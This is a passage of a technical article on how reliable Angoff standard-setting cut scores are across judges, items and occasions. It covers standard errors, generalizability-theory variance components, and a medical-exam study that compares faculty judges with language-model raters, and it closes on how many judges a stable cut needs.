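# Reliability of Angoff cut scores across judges, items and occasions

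## How panels set an Angoff cut score, and what can make it unstable

The Angoff method is a way to choose the score that separates passing from failing on a test. It uses a panel of judges who know the subject and usually also know the kind of people who take the test. For each question, or "item", every judge estimates the probability that a borderline examinee, an imagined test-taker who only just meets the standard, would answer correctly. These estimates are called Angoff ratings. The sum of one judge's ratings is the score that judge expects a borderline examinee to get, and the cut score is the average of these sums across the panel.

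William Angoff proposed the method in 1971, in a handbook chapter that Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American testing organisation, later reprinted as *Scales, Norms, and Equivalent Scores* (1984). The main text described a simpler version, in which judges decide only whether the borderline examinee would get each item right. The version with probabilities appeared in a footnote, but it became the prevailing one. Cizek, in *Setting Passing Scores* (1996), described it as the most widely used item-by-item method, with applications in schools, professional licensing and certification.

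A panel meets once, and its cut score may then decide the results of thousands of people. Other judges, other items or another day would have produced a somewhat different cut score, and reliability describes how large that difference is likely to be. *Test Reliability* (Livingston, 2018) defines reliability for test scores as consistency across occasions, editions of the test and the people who score it, and the same idea applies to cut scores.

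### From ratings to a cut score

Zieky and Perie, in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, divide the work into choosing the judges, defining the borderline, training, collecting the ratings and combining them. Defining the borderline needs the most care. Judges tend to picture a typical passing student, who is above the borderline. They need to picture the point where they can no longer distinguish the weakest person who deserves to pass from the strongest person who deserves to fail.

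In training, the judges learn what they will estimate and why, and how the organisers will turn their ratings into one number. They practise on sample items, and they often sit the test themselves first. Judges who dislike probabilities can imagine 100 borderline examinees and estimate how many would get the item right. On a multiple-choice item with four options, the rating should usually be at least 0.25, because someone guessing at random would be right a quarter of the time.

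Zieky and Perie recommend that judges first rate a few items alone and then announce their ratings. If the ratings are within about ten percentage points of each other, the panel moves on. If not, a judge with a high rating and a judge with a low one explain their reasons, and any judge may revise their rating. The panel then rates the remaining items the same way. Many panels add a second full round, often after the judges have seen how real examinees performed on each item.

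In the invented table below, four judges have rated five four-option items.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Judge's cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 3.50 |
| Judge B | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 2.60 |
| Judge C | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 3.60 |
| Judge D | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 3.10 |
| Mean | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.45 | **3.20** |

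Judge A's ratings add up to 3.50, which is the number of items Judge A expects a borderline examinee to get right on average. The four judges' cuts average 3.20, or 64% of the test. Scores are whole numbers, so an examinee would need to get four of the five items right to pass.

Panels usually combine the judges' cuts by taking the mean, but a single extreme judge can shift it. The median of these four cuts is 3.30. It is less affected by Judge B's low cut, but it discards most of the information the judges supplied. A trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest cuts and averages the rest, is a compromise, and here it is also 3.30.

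The procedure carries over to AI evaluations with little change. The items become tasks, and the borderline examinee becomes a model that is only just dangerous. The judges become a threshold panel, a group of experts who set the evaluation score at which a model counts as having a dangerous capability. Unlike teachers, who have met many students near the pass mark, the panel's members may never have seen a model near the threshold.

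### What a repetition could change

If Judge B had been replaced by someone as demanding as Judge C, the cut would have been 3.45 instead of 3.20, or 69% of the test instead of 64%. On a 100-item test with the same pattern of ratings, that is a difference of five points. Neither panel would necessarily have made a mistake, because judges differ in severity, meaning how high their ratings are on average compared with other judges' ratings. Zieky and Perie regard such differences as unavoidable, even among equally expert and well-trained judges.

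Replacing item 5, which the panel rates at 0.45, with an item it rates at 0.90 raises the cut score to 3.65. Some of that rise is appropriate, because the new test is easier and a borderline examinee should score higher on it. But if the judges misjudge how much easier the new item is, the cut score will rise by more or less than examinees' scores do, and the standard will change unintentionally.

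Judges also disagree about particular items in ways that their overall severity does not explain, which is called the judge-by-item interaction. Judges A, B and C expect item 5 to be the hardest, but Judge D expects item 4 to be. Judge D is also more lenient than Judge C over the whole test, yet gives item 3 a higher rating than Judge C does. One rating per judge and item is not enough to separate settled opinions from noise in this interaction.

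Ratings can also depend on the panel's discussion and on when the panel meets. The same four people might give different ratings a month later or after a different discussion. Cizek prints real ratings from 13 judges who rated ten items in two rounds. In the first round, the judges' average ratings ran from 57% to 82%, with a standard deviation of 6.90 points. In the second, they ran from 63% to 79%, with a standard deviation of 4.65 points. The cut score rose only slightly, from 72.6% to 73.8%. The narrower spread may be an improvement, but Cizek warns that it could also come from one participant dominating the discussion. In that case, a panel with a different dominant member might have converged on different ratings.

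These sources of instability need different remedies, so it helps to know their relative sizes. In *A comparison of the Nedelsky and Angoff cutting score procedures*, Brennan and Lockwood (1980) made an early attempt to quantify the expected variance in such cut scores. They used generalizability theory, which splits measurement error into its sources.

### Standard deviation and standard error

The judges' cuts in the invented table are 3.50, 2.60, 3.60 and 3.10. Their standard deviation, the typical distance of one judge's cut from the panel's average, is 0.45. The standard error of the mean is smaller:

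standard error = standard deviation ÷ √(number of judges) = 0.45 ÷ √4 ≈ 0.23

The standard deviation describes how much individual judges disagree. The standard error estimates how far the average would typically move if similar judges replaced them. With 16 judges who disagreed just as much, the standard deviation would still be about 0.45, but the standard error would fall to about 0.11.

Some texts use the same name for the standard deviation of the judges' cuts and the standard error of the final cut. *Setting Cut-Scores* (Ricker, 2006), a review of the Angoff method, defines the standard error of the final cut as the standard deviation of the judges' cuts. That definition can't be right, because it implies that a larger panel is no more precise than a small one.

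Mistaking the standard deviation of the judges' cuts for the standard error of their mean can reverse the decision on whether to accept a cut score. Kaftandjieva (2004), in *Standard Setting*, analyses the cuts of 15 judges on a language test. They average 89, with a standard deviation of 5.6 and so a standard error of 1.44. Kaftandjieva applies a common rule of thumb, which accepts the cut score if its standard error is less than half the error in examinees' own scores, 8.7 points on this test. The ratio is 0.17, so the cut score is accepted. Using 5.6 as the standard error would give a ratio of 0.64, and the cut score would be rejected. Kaftandjieva's own text at one point labels the 1.44 with the symbol for the standard deviation. Readers of a report on an Angoff panel should check whether the "standard error" is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of judges.

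Even the correct formula assumes that the judges are a random sample and rate independently. Cizek notes that organisers frequently violate these conditions, inviting people they know or people who can spare two days. Discussion then makes the ratings depend on one another. Ricker reports that MacCann and Stanley argue the standard error is inappropriate after the first round for this reason. Ricker also reports two replies: shared training makes judges dependent before they rate anything, and private final ratings can reduce the effect of discussion. The first reply seems to me to extend the problem to the first round more than it answers the objection.

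For Cizek's 13 judges, dividing the standard deviation of their cut scores by √13 gives a standard error of 1.9 points in the first round and 1.3 in the second. The gain is real if the judges drew closer because they understood the task better. But if they deferred to a colleague, 1.3 is too small, because a new panel would have a different colleague to defer to. The American testing associations' joint *Standards* of 1999, which Ricker quotes, call for an estimate of the variation to expect "if the standard-setting procedure were replicated". This includes variation from the discussion and training as well as the choice of judges, so the formula alone does not capture it.

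### Error in the cut and error in an examinee's score

The 8.7 points in Kaftandjieva's example are the standard error of measurement, or SEM. Imagine that one person could sit endless equivalent versions of a test without learning or tiring. The scores would scatter, because some versions would suit the person better and some guesses would be luckier. Psychometricians call the average of those scores the person's true score, and the SEM is the typical distance of a single score from it. In classical test theory, one of three frameworks for measurement error that Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, survey, it follows from the spread of scores and the test's reliability:

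SEM = standard deviation of examinees' scores × √(1 − reliability)

A test with a standard deviation of 15 points and a reliability of 0.84 has an SEM of 6 points. This calculation does not use the judges' ratings.

Whether an examinee passes depends on the gap between the score and the cut score, so errors in both matter. If the errors are independent, their squares add. In Kaftandjieva's example, the combined error is √(8.7² + 1.44²), or about 8.8 points, barely more than the SEM alone. The half-SEM rule follows the same reasoning, since a cut score with a standard error of half the SEM would make the combined error only 12% larger than the SEM.

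The rule has two weaknesses. First, as Kaftandjieva points out, an imprecise test makes it easier to satisfy. The larger the SEM, the more error the rule allows in the cut, although an imprecise test does not justify an imprecise cut. Second, measurement error and error in the cut affect examinees differently. Measurement error raises some scores and lowers others, and an examinee whose score was too low has another chance at a retest. Error in the cut shifts the standard in the same direction for everyone, so a cut set two points too high is too high for every examinee, both at the first sitting and at the retest.

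The errors in examinees' scores and in the cut score are also not always independent. Brennan and Lockwood treated them as uncorrelated, but Kane and Wilson objected in 1984, as Ricker recounts, that the score and the cut come from the same items. If a test happens to contain unusually hard items, examinees' scores drop. If the judges see that the items are hard, their ratings drop too, which lowers the cut score and cancels part of the error. If the judges misjudge which items are hard, the errors don't cancel in this way and can even add up.

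### A reliable cut can still be wrong

If all four judges in the table had forgotten about guessing, they would have rated the probability that a borderline examinee *knows* each answer and left out the one-in-four chance of guessing it. Correcting for this would add a quarter of the missing 1.80 points, raising the cut from 3.20 to 3.65. The 0.45-point error is twice the standard error, but the spread of the judges' cuts would not reveal it. Adding a hundred judges with the same misunderstanding would shrink the standard error without correcting the cut. Cizek uses a similar case as an exercise, in which judges who give four-option items ratings of 5%, 10% or 15% have probably not been told about guessing or have ignored it.

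A cut score is reliable if repeating the procedure would give nearly the same number. It is valid, roughly, if there are good grounds for reading that number as the standard the panel was supposed to express. According to Kaftandjieva, consistency cannot guarantee validity, but a lack of consistency can seriously damage a cut score's credibility.

Some critics doubt that judges can do the task at all. A 1993 National Academy of Education report on the Angoff method's use in the National Assessment of Educational Progress, the American survey of school achievement, called the procedure "fundamentally flawed". The report suggested that judges may be unable to form and keep a picture of a borderline student, and it recommended that the survey abandon item-by-item methods. Three years later, Cizek observed that few researchers had tested those claims. Impara and Plake (1998, cited by Kaftandjieva)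 studied how well judges estimate the proportion of examinees who will answer an item correctly, and concluded that methods relying on such estimates may be questionable. Katz adds in *Standard Setting Panelist Cognition* (2019) that the field's many rules of thumb are not based on detailed knowledge of what judges think about as they rate.

Zieky and Perie propose a "reality check", in which the cut is compared with the performance of real test-takers and chosen some other way if it doesn't describe borderline people. This is sensible, but Ricker points out that judges who see performance data and each other's ratings will agree more, and beyond some point their agreement no longer reflects what they believed.

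### Is there a true cut to find?

Calling a cut score "wrong" seems to imply that a right one exists, and early writers mostly assumed that one does. Richard Jaeger, a measurement specialist whom Cizek quotes, wrote in 1989 that they treated the standard like an unknown quantity in a population and the panel as a sample for estimating it. On this view, if the judges share no common bias, the standard error is the typical distance between the panel's cut score and the true one.

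Gene Glass attacked the assumption in 1978, arguing that every attempt to derive such a standard is "either blatantly arbitrary or derives from a set of arbitrary premises". The usual reply was that a judgment can be arbitrary, in the sense of resting on values, without being capricious. But Jaeger collected 32 pairs of cuts that different methods had produced for the same test, and found that the larger cut was on average 5.3 times the smaller, and in one pair 42 times. Defenders said that different instructions naturally lead to different results. Kaftandjieva finds this unconvincing, and I agree, because methods that set a cut for the same test should give similar results, just as different shops' scales should give about the same weight for five apples.

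Many specialists responded by giving up the idea that a true cut score exists. Cizek proposed in 1993 that standard setting resembles due process in law. On this view, a cut score is justified, much like a verdict, if qualified people reached it by properly following a rational set of rules, and there is no true cut score for it to match. Zieky and Perie likewise deny that perfect judges with a perfect method would discover a "true" cut score. In 2004 Kaftandjieva called Cizek's view the prevalent one.

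Mark Reckase, another measurement specialist, took a less extreme view in 2000. He suggested that although no true standard exists in the world, each judge has a theoretical cut, the one they would set if they fully understood the test, the policy and the procedure. In his view, a method does well if it recovers that cut from the ratings. *Standard-setting methods as measurement processes* (Nichols, Twing and colleagues, 2010) also disputes the charge of blatant arbitrariness and defends standard setting as a form of measurement.

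Reckase's position is the most useful for studying reliability because it defines what the panel is estimating, which is the average of the cut scores that all eligible judges have in mind. A panel's cut score can differ from that average because its members are not typical of eligible judges, or because their ratings do not match the cut scores they intend. The second problem is sometimes visible in a single judge's ratings, when ratings on different items imply different levels of ability for the borderline examinee.

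Reliability still matters under the due-process view, because Cizek's account requires people to apply the rules consistently as well as to state them. If two equally qualified panels follow the same rules on the same test, and an examinee passes under one panel's cut score but fails under the other's, that examinee has a fair complaint, whether or not either score is near a true cut.

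## Separating judge, item and interaction variance

When two qualified panels set different cut scores for the same test, their judges may differ in severity, in their opinions of particular items, or in both. Generalizability theory separates these differences by dividing the variance of the ratings into variance components, each of which comes from one source, such as judges or items.

The analyst first has to decide what would change if the procedure were repeated. Lee and Harris point out that no definition of a repetition is right for every purpose, and that a statistic based on the wrong one can overstate or understate reliability. For a test whose items are already chosen, the natural repetition keeps those items and uses new judges from the same pool.

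### A model of a single rating

In the simplest design, known as a crossed design, every judge rates every item once. Each rating is then a sum of four parts:

rating = overall mean + judge effect + item effect + interaction

In the invented table, Judge D rated item 4 at 0.40. The overall mean of the 20 ratings is 0.64. Judge D's ratings average 0.62, so the judge effect is −0.02. Item 4 averages 0.55 across the judges, so the item effect is −0.09. Adding both effects to the overall mean gives an expected rating of 0.53. Judge D's actual rating was 0.13 lower, so the interaction is −0.13.

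Verhelst (2004), in *Generalizability Theory*, sets out the same model for people answering test questions, with a person effect in place of the judge effect. The effects of each kind average zero over the whole population of judges and items, and the model assumes that they are independent of one another. It follows that their variances add up:

variance of a rating = judge variance + item variance + interaction variance

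The interaction is the hardest of these to interpret. Judge D may have a settled view that item 4 is harder than colleagues think, or may have misread the question. Verhelst explains that both end up in the same cell of the table. To separate them, Judge D would have to rate item 4 again without remembering the first rating.

Interaction variance also includes differences in how widely judges spread their ratings. Suppose two judges rank the items in the same order of difficulty, but one gives ratings from 0.40 to 0.95 and the other from 0.60 to 0.75. Much of the difference between their ratings then counts as interaction.

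The judges must also work independently. Verhelst warns that joint decisions make the results of such an analysis "misleading and useless". A panel that discusses its ratings should therefore keep each judge's ratings from before the discussion.

### Estimating the components from mean squares

The usual way to estimate the components is analysis of variance. For the invented table, it gives these results:

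| Source | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square | Variance component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 0.1240 | 3 | 0.0413 | 0.0071 |
| Items | 0.4680 | 4 | 0.1170 | 0.0278 |
| Interaction | 0.0710 | 12 | 0.0059 | 0.0059 |

To find the sum of squares for judges, the analyst squares the four judge effects, adds the squares and multiplies the total by five, because each effect is present in five ratings. For items, the analyst does the same with the five item effects but multiplies by four. For the interaction, the analyst only squares and adds the 20 remainders. Dividing each sum of squares by its degrees of freedom, the number of effects that are free to vary, gives the mean square. Judges have three degrees of freedom because the four effects must add up to zero, so any three determine the fourth.

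The mean square for judges does not yet measure severity alone. Even if all four judges were equally severe, their averages would differ a little, because each judge's interactions with five items rarely cancel out exactly. The estimates remove this contribution by subtraction:

judge variance = (judge mean square − interaction mean square) ÷ number of items

item variance = (item mean square − interaction mean square) ÷ number of judges

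interaction variance = interaction mean square

For judges, the variance component is (0.0413 − 0.0059) ÷ 5, or 0.0071. Taking the square root of each component puts it on the same scale as the ratings. Judges typically differ from the average severity by about 8 percentage points, and items differ from the average difficulty by about 17. A single rating typically differs by another 8 points from what its judge's severity and its item's difficulty would predict.

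If a component's true value is close to zero, the subtraction can produce a negative estimate, even though a variance can't be negative. Verhelst notes that analysts usually treat small negative estimates as zero. The method also extends to more complicated designs. Brennan's *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory* gives the formulas for a writing test with persons, essay prompts and markers, which has seven components to estimate instead of three.

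A spreadsheet can do the calculation for an Angoff panel, and online tools can automate it. *Rapid reliability assessment of Angoff standard setting* (Tavakol, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) introduced an online calculator from the University of Nottingham.

### The standard error for a fixed set of items

The cut score, expressed as a percentage of the test, is the average of all the ratings. Averaging both sides of the model gives:

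cut = overall mean + average judge effect + average item effect + average interaction

If a new panel rates the same items, the overall mean and the average item effect stay the same, so they add no error. The average judge effect does change. The average of several independent quantities has the variance of a single one divided by their number, so this part contributes the judge variance divided by the number of judges. The new judges also bring new opinions about every item. The cut averages over one interaction for each combination of judge and item, so this part contributes the interaction variance divided by judges times items. Adding the two and taking the square root gives the standard error:

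standard error of the cut = √(judge variance ÷ judges + interaction variance ÷ (judges × items))

For the invented table, this is √(0.0071 ÷ 4 + 0.0059 ÷ 20), or about 0.045. On a five-item test that is 0.23 of an item, the same value we got earlier by dividing the standard deviation of the judges' cuts by √4. The two methods always agree for a crossed design, because the spread of the cuts reflects both each judge's severity and the average of that judge's interactions.

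Variance components help identify the sources of error and predict how much error another design would produce, though they aren't needed to find the standard error for a fixed set of items. A longer test reduces the interaction's contribution to the error but not the judges' contribution, which can be reduced only by using more judges or judges who differ less in severity. If the items are also treated as a random sample, item variance can add to the error. *Examining the Precision of Cut Scores Within a Generalizability Theory Framework* (Clauser, Kane and Clauser, 2019) studies this question closely.

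### Brennan and Lockwood's comparison of two methods

In *A comparison of the Nedelsky and Angoff cutting score procedures*, Brennan and Lockwood compare Angoff's method with an older one that Leo Nedelsky proposed in 1954 for multiple-choice tests. For each item, a Nedelsky judge crosses out the wrong options that a borderline examinee would recognise as wrong, rather than estimating a probability directly. The method assumes that the examinee guesses among the remaining options, so if two remain, the implied probability of a correct answer is one half.

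Both methods produce a table of probabilities with one row per judge and one column per item, and both compute a cut score from it in the same way, so the same variance model fits both. Brennan and Lockwood used this model to compare the methods on experimental test data. They also considered how disagreement among judges affects the dependability of the test's measurements. They concluded that the differences between the methods may matter more than their apparent similarities.

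Brennan and Lockwood's main concern was the Nedelsky scale. On a four-option item, a judge can only arrive at 0.25, 0.33, 0.50 or 1.00, so a judge who believes that a borderline examinee has a 75% chance of success cannot express that. They thought this restriction might be reason enough to seriously question using the method in certain contexts.

Item 1 of the invented table shows how the restriction can affect the variance components. The Angoff ratings were 0.90, 0.80, 0.95 and 0.95. Under Nedelsky's method, Judges A, C and D might cross out all three wrong options, while Judge B leaves one in. The ratings would then be 1.00, 0.50, 1.00 and 1.00, and the largest disagreement would grow from 15 percentage points to 50. If different judges leave in one wrong option on different items, the interaction variance grows. If Judge B habitually leaves one in, the judge variance grows too, and the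 cut score depends more on whether the panel includes someone like Judge B.

The choice of method also affects the cut score. According to Subkoviak, Kane and Duncan (2002), the Nedelsky method tended to give the lowest passing score in earlier comparisons. They add that this does not show that the method is less accurate, because those studies had no "correct" passing score to compare it with. Their own experiment generated one to make that comparison possible.

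### Ten faculty judges and five language models

Kassab, Shadan and colleagues (2026) give an example with all the numbers needed for the formula in *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education*. They studied a final examination in basic medical science at a medical school in the United Arab Emirates. It had 120 four-option questions, and 73 second-year students took it.

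Ten faculty members who had taught the curriculum for at least two years served as judges. They attended two one-hour training sessions, rated five practice questions and discussed their differences. They also received the students' past grade averages, meant to give them a similar idea of the borderline. Each judge then rated all 120 items alone, with the correct answers provided. The judges did not discuss the items or try to reach a consensus, so their ratings suit the model well.

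Five language models rated the same items. Each received the training slides, the grade averages, the questions and answers, and a standard prompt to act as a faculty judge. No model had access to the faculty ratings or to another model's output. The variances below are in squared percentage points.

| | Ten faculty judges | Five language models |
|---|---|---|
| Cut score | 69.13% | 68.94% |
| Item variance | 58.94 | 126.36 |
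| Judge variance | 52.64 | 7.12 |
| Interaction variance | 209.50 | 136.24 |
| Standard error of the cut | 2.33 points | 1.28 points |

The standard errors follow directly from the components:

faculty judges: √(52.64 ÷ 10 + 209.50 ÷ 1,200) = √(5.264 + 0.175) = 2.33

language models: √(7.12 ÷ 5 + 136.24 ÷ 600) = √(1.424 + 0.227) = 1.28

Kassab and colleagues report the same two figures under the name "root mean squared error". The standard deviation of the judges' average ratings is 7.38 points, and dividing it by √10 gives 2.33, which confirms the first figure.

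The interaction makes up 65% of the variance in the faculty ratings. Kassab and colleagues describe it as the most significant source of variance, which is true for a single rating, but it hardly affects the cut score because the 1,200 separate interactions largely cancel out. Differences in judges' severity make up only 16% of the variance in the ratings but 97% of the error variance in the cut score, because they are averaged over only ten judges.

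Seven judges averaged between 59% and 69%, while the other three averaged 77%, 79% and 81%. Replacing one of the three strict judges with a typical judge from the seven would have lowered the cut score by about 1.4 points. Kassab and colleagues suggest that differences in the judges' subject expertise may have contributed to the variation. The definition of a borderline student may also have been too vague. It described someone who studies an average amount, knows enough for a borderline pass and struggles to score above the cut-off. This gives judges little help in deciding how much such a student knows, because the panel hasn't set the cut-off yet.

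Differences in severity can be far smaller when people follow detailed rules. Verhelst reports an analysis of reading items from PISA, the international survey of school students, in which four markers in each of five countries scored students' answers. The markers' severity accounted for at most 0.02% of the variance. They scored real answers using carefully written rules, whereas an Angoff judge has to imagine the student. Kassab and colleagues note that earlier studies of Angoff panels for progress tests found less variance between judges than theirs did.

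The language models' smaller standard error is weaker evidence than it looks because it is estimated from only five models. If the judges' averages follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the standard error is about 0.8 to 3.7 points for the models and 1.6 to 4.3 points for the faculty panel. A standard two-sided test at the 5% level would not rule out that the two groups vary equally.

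The formula also assumes that the judges are independent, and Kassab and colleagues acknowledge that similar training data and architectures may have made the models converge. An error that all five models share would shift their cut score without increasing the standard error. Each model rated the items only once, so the study could not measure how much a model's ratings would vary between runs.

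Kassab and colleagues compared the two cut scores with a paired t-test across the 120 items and found no significant difference. That test treats the items as a sample and the judges as fixed, so it doesn't show whether other judges and other models would also agree. Combining the two panels' standard errors gives a standard error of √(2.33² + 1.28²), or about 2.7 points, for the difference between them. The observed difference was only 0.2 points, but the data are compatible with a true difference of five points in either direction.

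### What G and Φ measure

Generalizability theory also has two coefficients that run from 0 to 1, the generalizability coefficient G and the index of dependability Φ. For the faculty panel, Kassab and colleagues report a G of 0.738 and a Φ of 0.692. These values measure how well the panel distinguishes between items, so they do not support the paper's interpretation of them as signs of "acceptable dependability for both relative and absolute pass and fail decisions".

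Brennan's hypothetical writing test shows where the usual interpretation comes from. Each person writes three essays, and two markers score each essay. The test is meant to tell the persons apart, so generalizability theory calls them the objects of measurement. G compares the variance between persons with the errors that affect their ranking. Φ also includes errors that shift everyone's score, such as a hard set of prompts, so it suits decisions about whether a person has reached a fixed standard. In this example G is 0.74 and Φ is 0.68, almost the same values as in the medical study.

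A table of Angoff ratings contains no examinees, however. It contains judges and items, and the calculation puts the items in the place of the persons:

G = item variance ÷ (item variance + interaction variance ÷ judges) = 58.94 ÷ (58.94 + 20.95) = 0.738

Φ = item variance ÷ (item variance + (judge variance + interaction variance) ÷ judges) = 58.94 ÷ (58.94 + 26.21) = 0.692

The G of 0.738 therefore describes how consistently panels of ten such judges would rank the items by difficulty. Φ describes how well a panel's average rating for an item would match the average of all eligible judges, relative to how much the items differ. Neither formula contains the students' scores or the cut score.

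Suppose that the 120 items on a test are equally hard, that ten judges are equally severe, and that their ratings of single items differ only by random errors of about five percentage points. Over 120 items these errors almost cancel out, and the standard error of the cut is only 0.14 percentage points. Any other panel of this kind would set practically the same cut. But G and Φ are both zero, because the item variance is zero.

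G can also stay the same while the cut score becomes less precise. If the faculty judges' differences in severity were twice as large, the judge variance would quadruple and the standard error of the cut would rise from 2.33 to 4.61 points. G would still be 0.738, because its formula leaves out the judge variance, which causes nearly all the error in this panel's cut. Φ would fall, but only to 0.58. A decision study based on G has the same limitation. Kassab and colleagues project that G would rise from 0.530 with four judges to 0.849 with 20, which shows how much better a larger panel would rank the items but doesn't show how stable its cut score would be.

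The same problem affects the comparison with the language models, whose G was 0.823. Kassab and colleagues describe this as higher reliability from half as many judges. The models' ratings differed more between easy and hard items, and that alone explains the higher value. If the five models had kept their own interaction variance but had the faculty panel's item variance, their G would have been 0.68, below the faculty panel's.

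G is useful when the question is about items. Kassab and colleagues compared the panel's average rating for each item with the percentage of students who answered it correctly. The correlation was 0.437 for the faculty judges and 0.552 for the models. Unreliable averages weaken such a correlation, and G can be used to estimate by how much. Dividing by the square root of G raises the correlations to about 0.51 and 0.61, so disagreement among judges explains only a small part of the mismatch. Some of the rest may arise because the percentages describe all 73 students, while the judges were estimating how borderline students would perform.

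Brennan (2003), in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*, advises that such coefficients almost always need to be reported with other information, especially about error variances. For a cut score, the error variance is the main result. One panel rating one test produces a single cut score, so a coefficient has no variation between cut scores to compare with the error. The standard error does not require this comparison and is in the same units as the students' marks.

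Judging the pass/fail decisions themselves requires the examinees' marks. The exam's standard error of measurement was about 4.5 points, and the standard error of the faculty panel's cut score was 52% of that, slightly above the 50% limit set by a rule of thumb.

Kassab and colleagues lowered each cut by one standard error of measurement before applying it, which gave 64.67% for the faculty judges and 64.48% for the models. Both cuts passed the same 52 students, and they reported this as perfect agreement. But with 120 questions, the cuts correspond to 77.6 and 77.4 correct answers. A student needs 78 to pass under either one, so the two cuts had to pass the same students.

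The study's third cut score came from a formula based on the score of the student at the 95th percentile. After the same adjustment, it was 68.20%, or 82 correct answers, and five students who had passed under the other two cuts failed under this one. It was 3.5 points higher than the faculty panel's cut, about one and a half times the standard error, so a different panel of ten could plausibly have set a cut that failed the same five students.

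## How many judges a stable cut needs

A decision study estimates how much more stable the medical school's cut score would have been with a larger panel. The analyst keeps the variance components from the panel that met and recalculates the standard error for other numbers of judges.

### Projected error for other panel sizes

With the faculty panel's variance components and the same 120 items, only the number of judges changes:

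standard error = √(52.64 ÷ judges + 209.50 ÷ (120 × judges)) = 7.37 ÷ √judges

| Judges | Standard error in percentage points | Standard error in items | Reduction per added judge, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.26 | 5.1 | |
| 5 | 3.30 | 4.0 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 2.33 | 2.8 | 0.19 |
| 15 | 1.90 | 2.3 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 1.65 | 2.0 | 0.05 |

Increasing the panel from three judges to five reduces the error by almost one point, and increasing it from five to ten reduces the error by about as much again. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of judges, so halving it takes four times as many judges. The school would need 30 more judges to halve the error of its ten-judge panel.

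More items would barely have reduced the standard error, because they do not reduce the differences in severity among the judges. Doubling the test from 120 to 240 items of the same kind would have lowered the ten judges' standard error from 2.33 points to 2.31, and an unlimited number of items would have lowered it to 2.29. Adding an eleventh judge instead would have lowered it to 2.22. Twenty judges rating 120 items would have produced as many ratings as ten judges rating 240, but with a standard error of 1.65.

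Making judges more alike in severity can be an alternative to adding judges. If better training had halved the judge variance, ten judges would have had a standard error of 1.68 points, about the same as 20 judges with the original training. This holds only if the judges still rate independently.

A panel that uses the median of the judges' cuts needs more judges than one that uses the mean to reach the same precision. In *Estimating the Standard Error of the Judging*, MacCann and Stanley (2004) put the standard error of the median about 25% higher than that of the mean when the judges' cuts follow a normal distribution. At that rate, a median needs about 16 judges to be as precise as the mean of ten. If one or two judges are extreme, the median can be worth using despite the loss of precision.

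### The studies behind the usual advice

Published recommendations range from five to 30 judges (Shulruf, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2016, *Insights into the Angoff method*). Some of the lower numbers come from practice. Kaftandjieva reports that Livingston and Zieky (1982) suggested at least five judges, and that Biddle (1993) recommended seven to ten based on American court cases. Court cases can indicate whether a cut score would survive a lawsuit, but not how much it would change with another panel. In New South Wales, panels of six to nine experienced teachers set the cuts for school examinations that about 80,000 students take each year.

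Research on the reliability of the ratings produced somewhat higher numbers. In *Methodological and Psychometric Issues in Setting Cutoff Scores Using the Angoff Method*, Maurer, Alexander and colleagues (1991) compared expert and non-expert judges on items whose "true" scores they could estimate. The results suggested that expertise makes ratings more accurate and more reliable. Kaftandjieva cites the study as finding that adequately reliable Angoff ratings require at least 9 to 11 judges. A panel with less expertise would presumably need more judges.

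Hurtz and Hertz (1999) applied generalizability theory to panel size and, as Kaftandjieva reports, recommended 10 to 15 judges. They also wanted the panel to represent as many groups and specialisations within the profession as possible. Judges on such a panel may disagree more, which raises the panel's standard error, but their average is a better estimate of what the whole profession thinks than the average of ten people from one department.

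Fowell, Fewtrell and McLaughlin (2008), in *Estimating the Minimum Number of Judges Required for Test-centred Standard Setting*, chose a tolerable error and then worked out how many judges would achieve it. They analysed written papers from the medical degree at Liverpool, where panels used a modified Angoff method for short-answer questions and the Ebel method, in which judges also assess the items, for extended matching questions. The standard errors ranged from 0.9 to 2.2 points. Using the average variances for each type of paper, they estimated that a standard error below 2 points would require at least ten judges before discussion or six after it. Their decision studies also indicated that adding questions would not significantly improve reliability.

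The figure of six judges is doubtful because it comes from the spread of the cuts after the judges had influenced one another. In some courses of New South Wales's Year 12 examinations, MacCann and Stanley found that all the judges agreed on the cuts by the final stage. The formula then gives a standard error of zero, and a decision study would imply that a single judge is enough. To find out how much discussion stabilises a cut, organisers would have to take several independent panels through the whole procedure. Without that evidence, ten is the safer figure from the Liverpool data.

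The number also depends on who the judges are. Kassab and colleagues cite two studies by Verhoeven and colleagues of a progress test, which samples everything medical students should learn during their degree. In the 1999 study, eight recent graduates rated 146 items, and Verhoeven and colleagues estimated from the ratings that ten such judges could set the cut for a full 250-item test with a precision of one percentage point. In the 2002 study, 14 of the test's item writers rated the same items. They differed more in severity than the graduates did, and an acceptable error would have required 39 such judges, which Verhoeven and colleagues considered unfeasible.

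The two groups also set very different standards. The item writers' cut would have failed 57% of the students and the graduates' cut 7%. Adding more item writers would have made their cut more precise but no closer to the graduates' cut, because the two groups expected different things of a borderline student.

The true cut is unknown for real panels, so Shulruf and colleagues simulated panels for which it was known. They generated 100 panels for each combination of seven panel sizes (5 to 80 judges) and seven test lengths (5 to 80 items), and gave each judge a random accuracy and severity. On tests with ten or fewer items, adding judges made the cut clearly more precise until the panel reached about 30. On longer tests, adding judges beyond 15 to 20 had little effect.

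It is hard to say what counts as a "little" effect because the simulated errors have no unit that corresponds to points on a real test. For the medical school, going from 15 judges to 20 would still have removed a quarter of a point. The error also keeps falling with the square root of the panel's size, even where the curve looks flat, so the simulation doesn't show when to stop adding judges.

Shulruf and colleagues also found that panels of mixed expertise set more precise cuts than panels of experts alone, which seems to contradict Maurer and colleagues. But their simulation assumes that experts are stricter than novices and that the true cut lies at the average severity, so a panel of experts alone tends to set its cut too high. The advantage of mixed panels largely follows from this assumption and is weak evidence about real experts.

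### Why the recommendations differ

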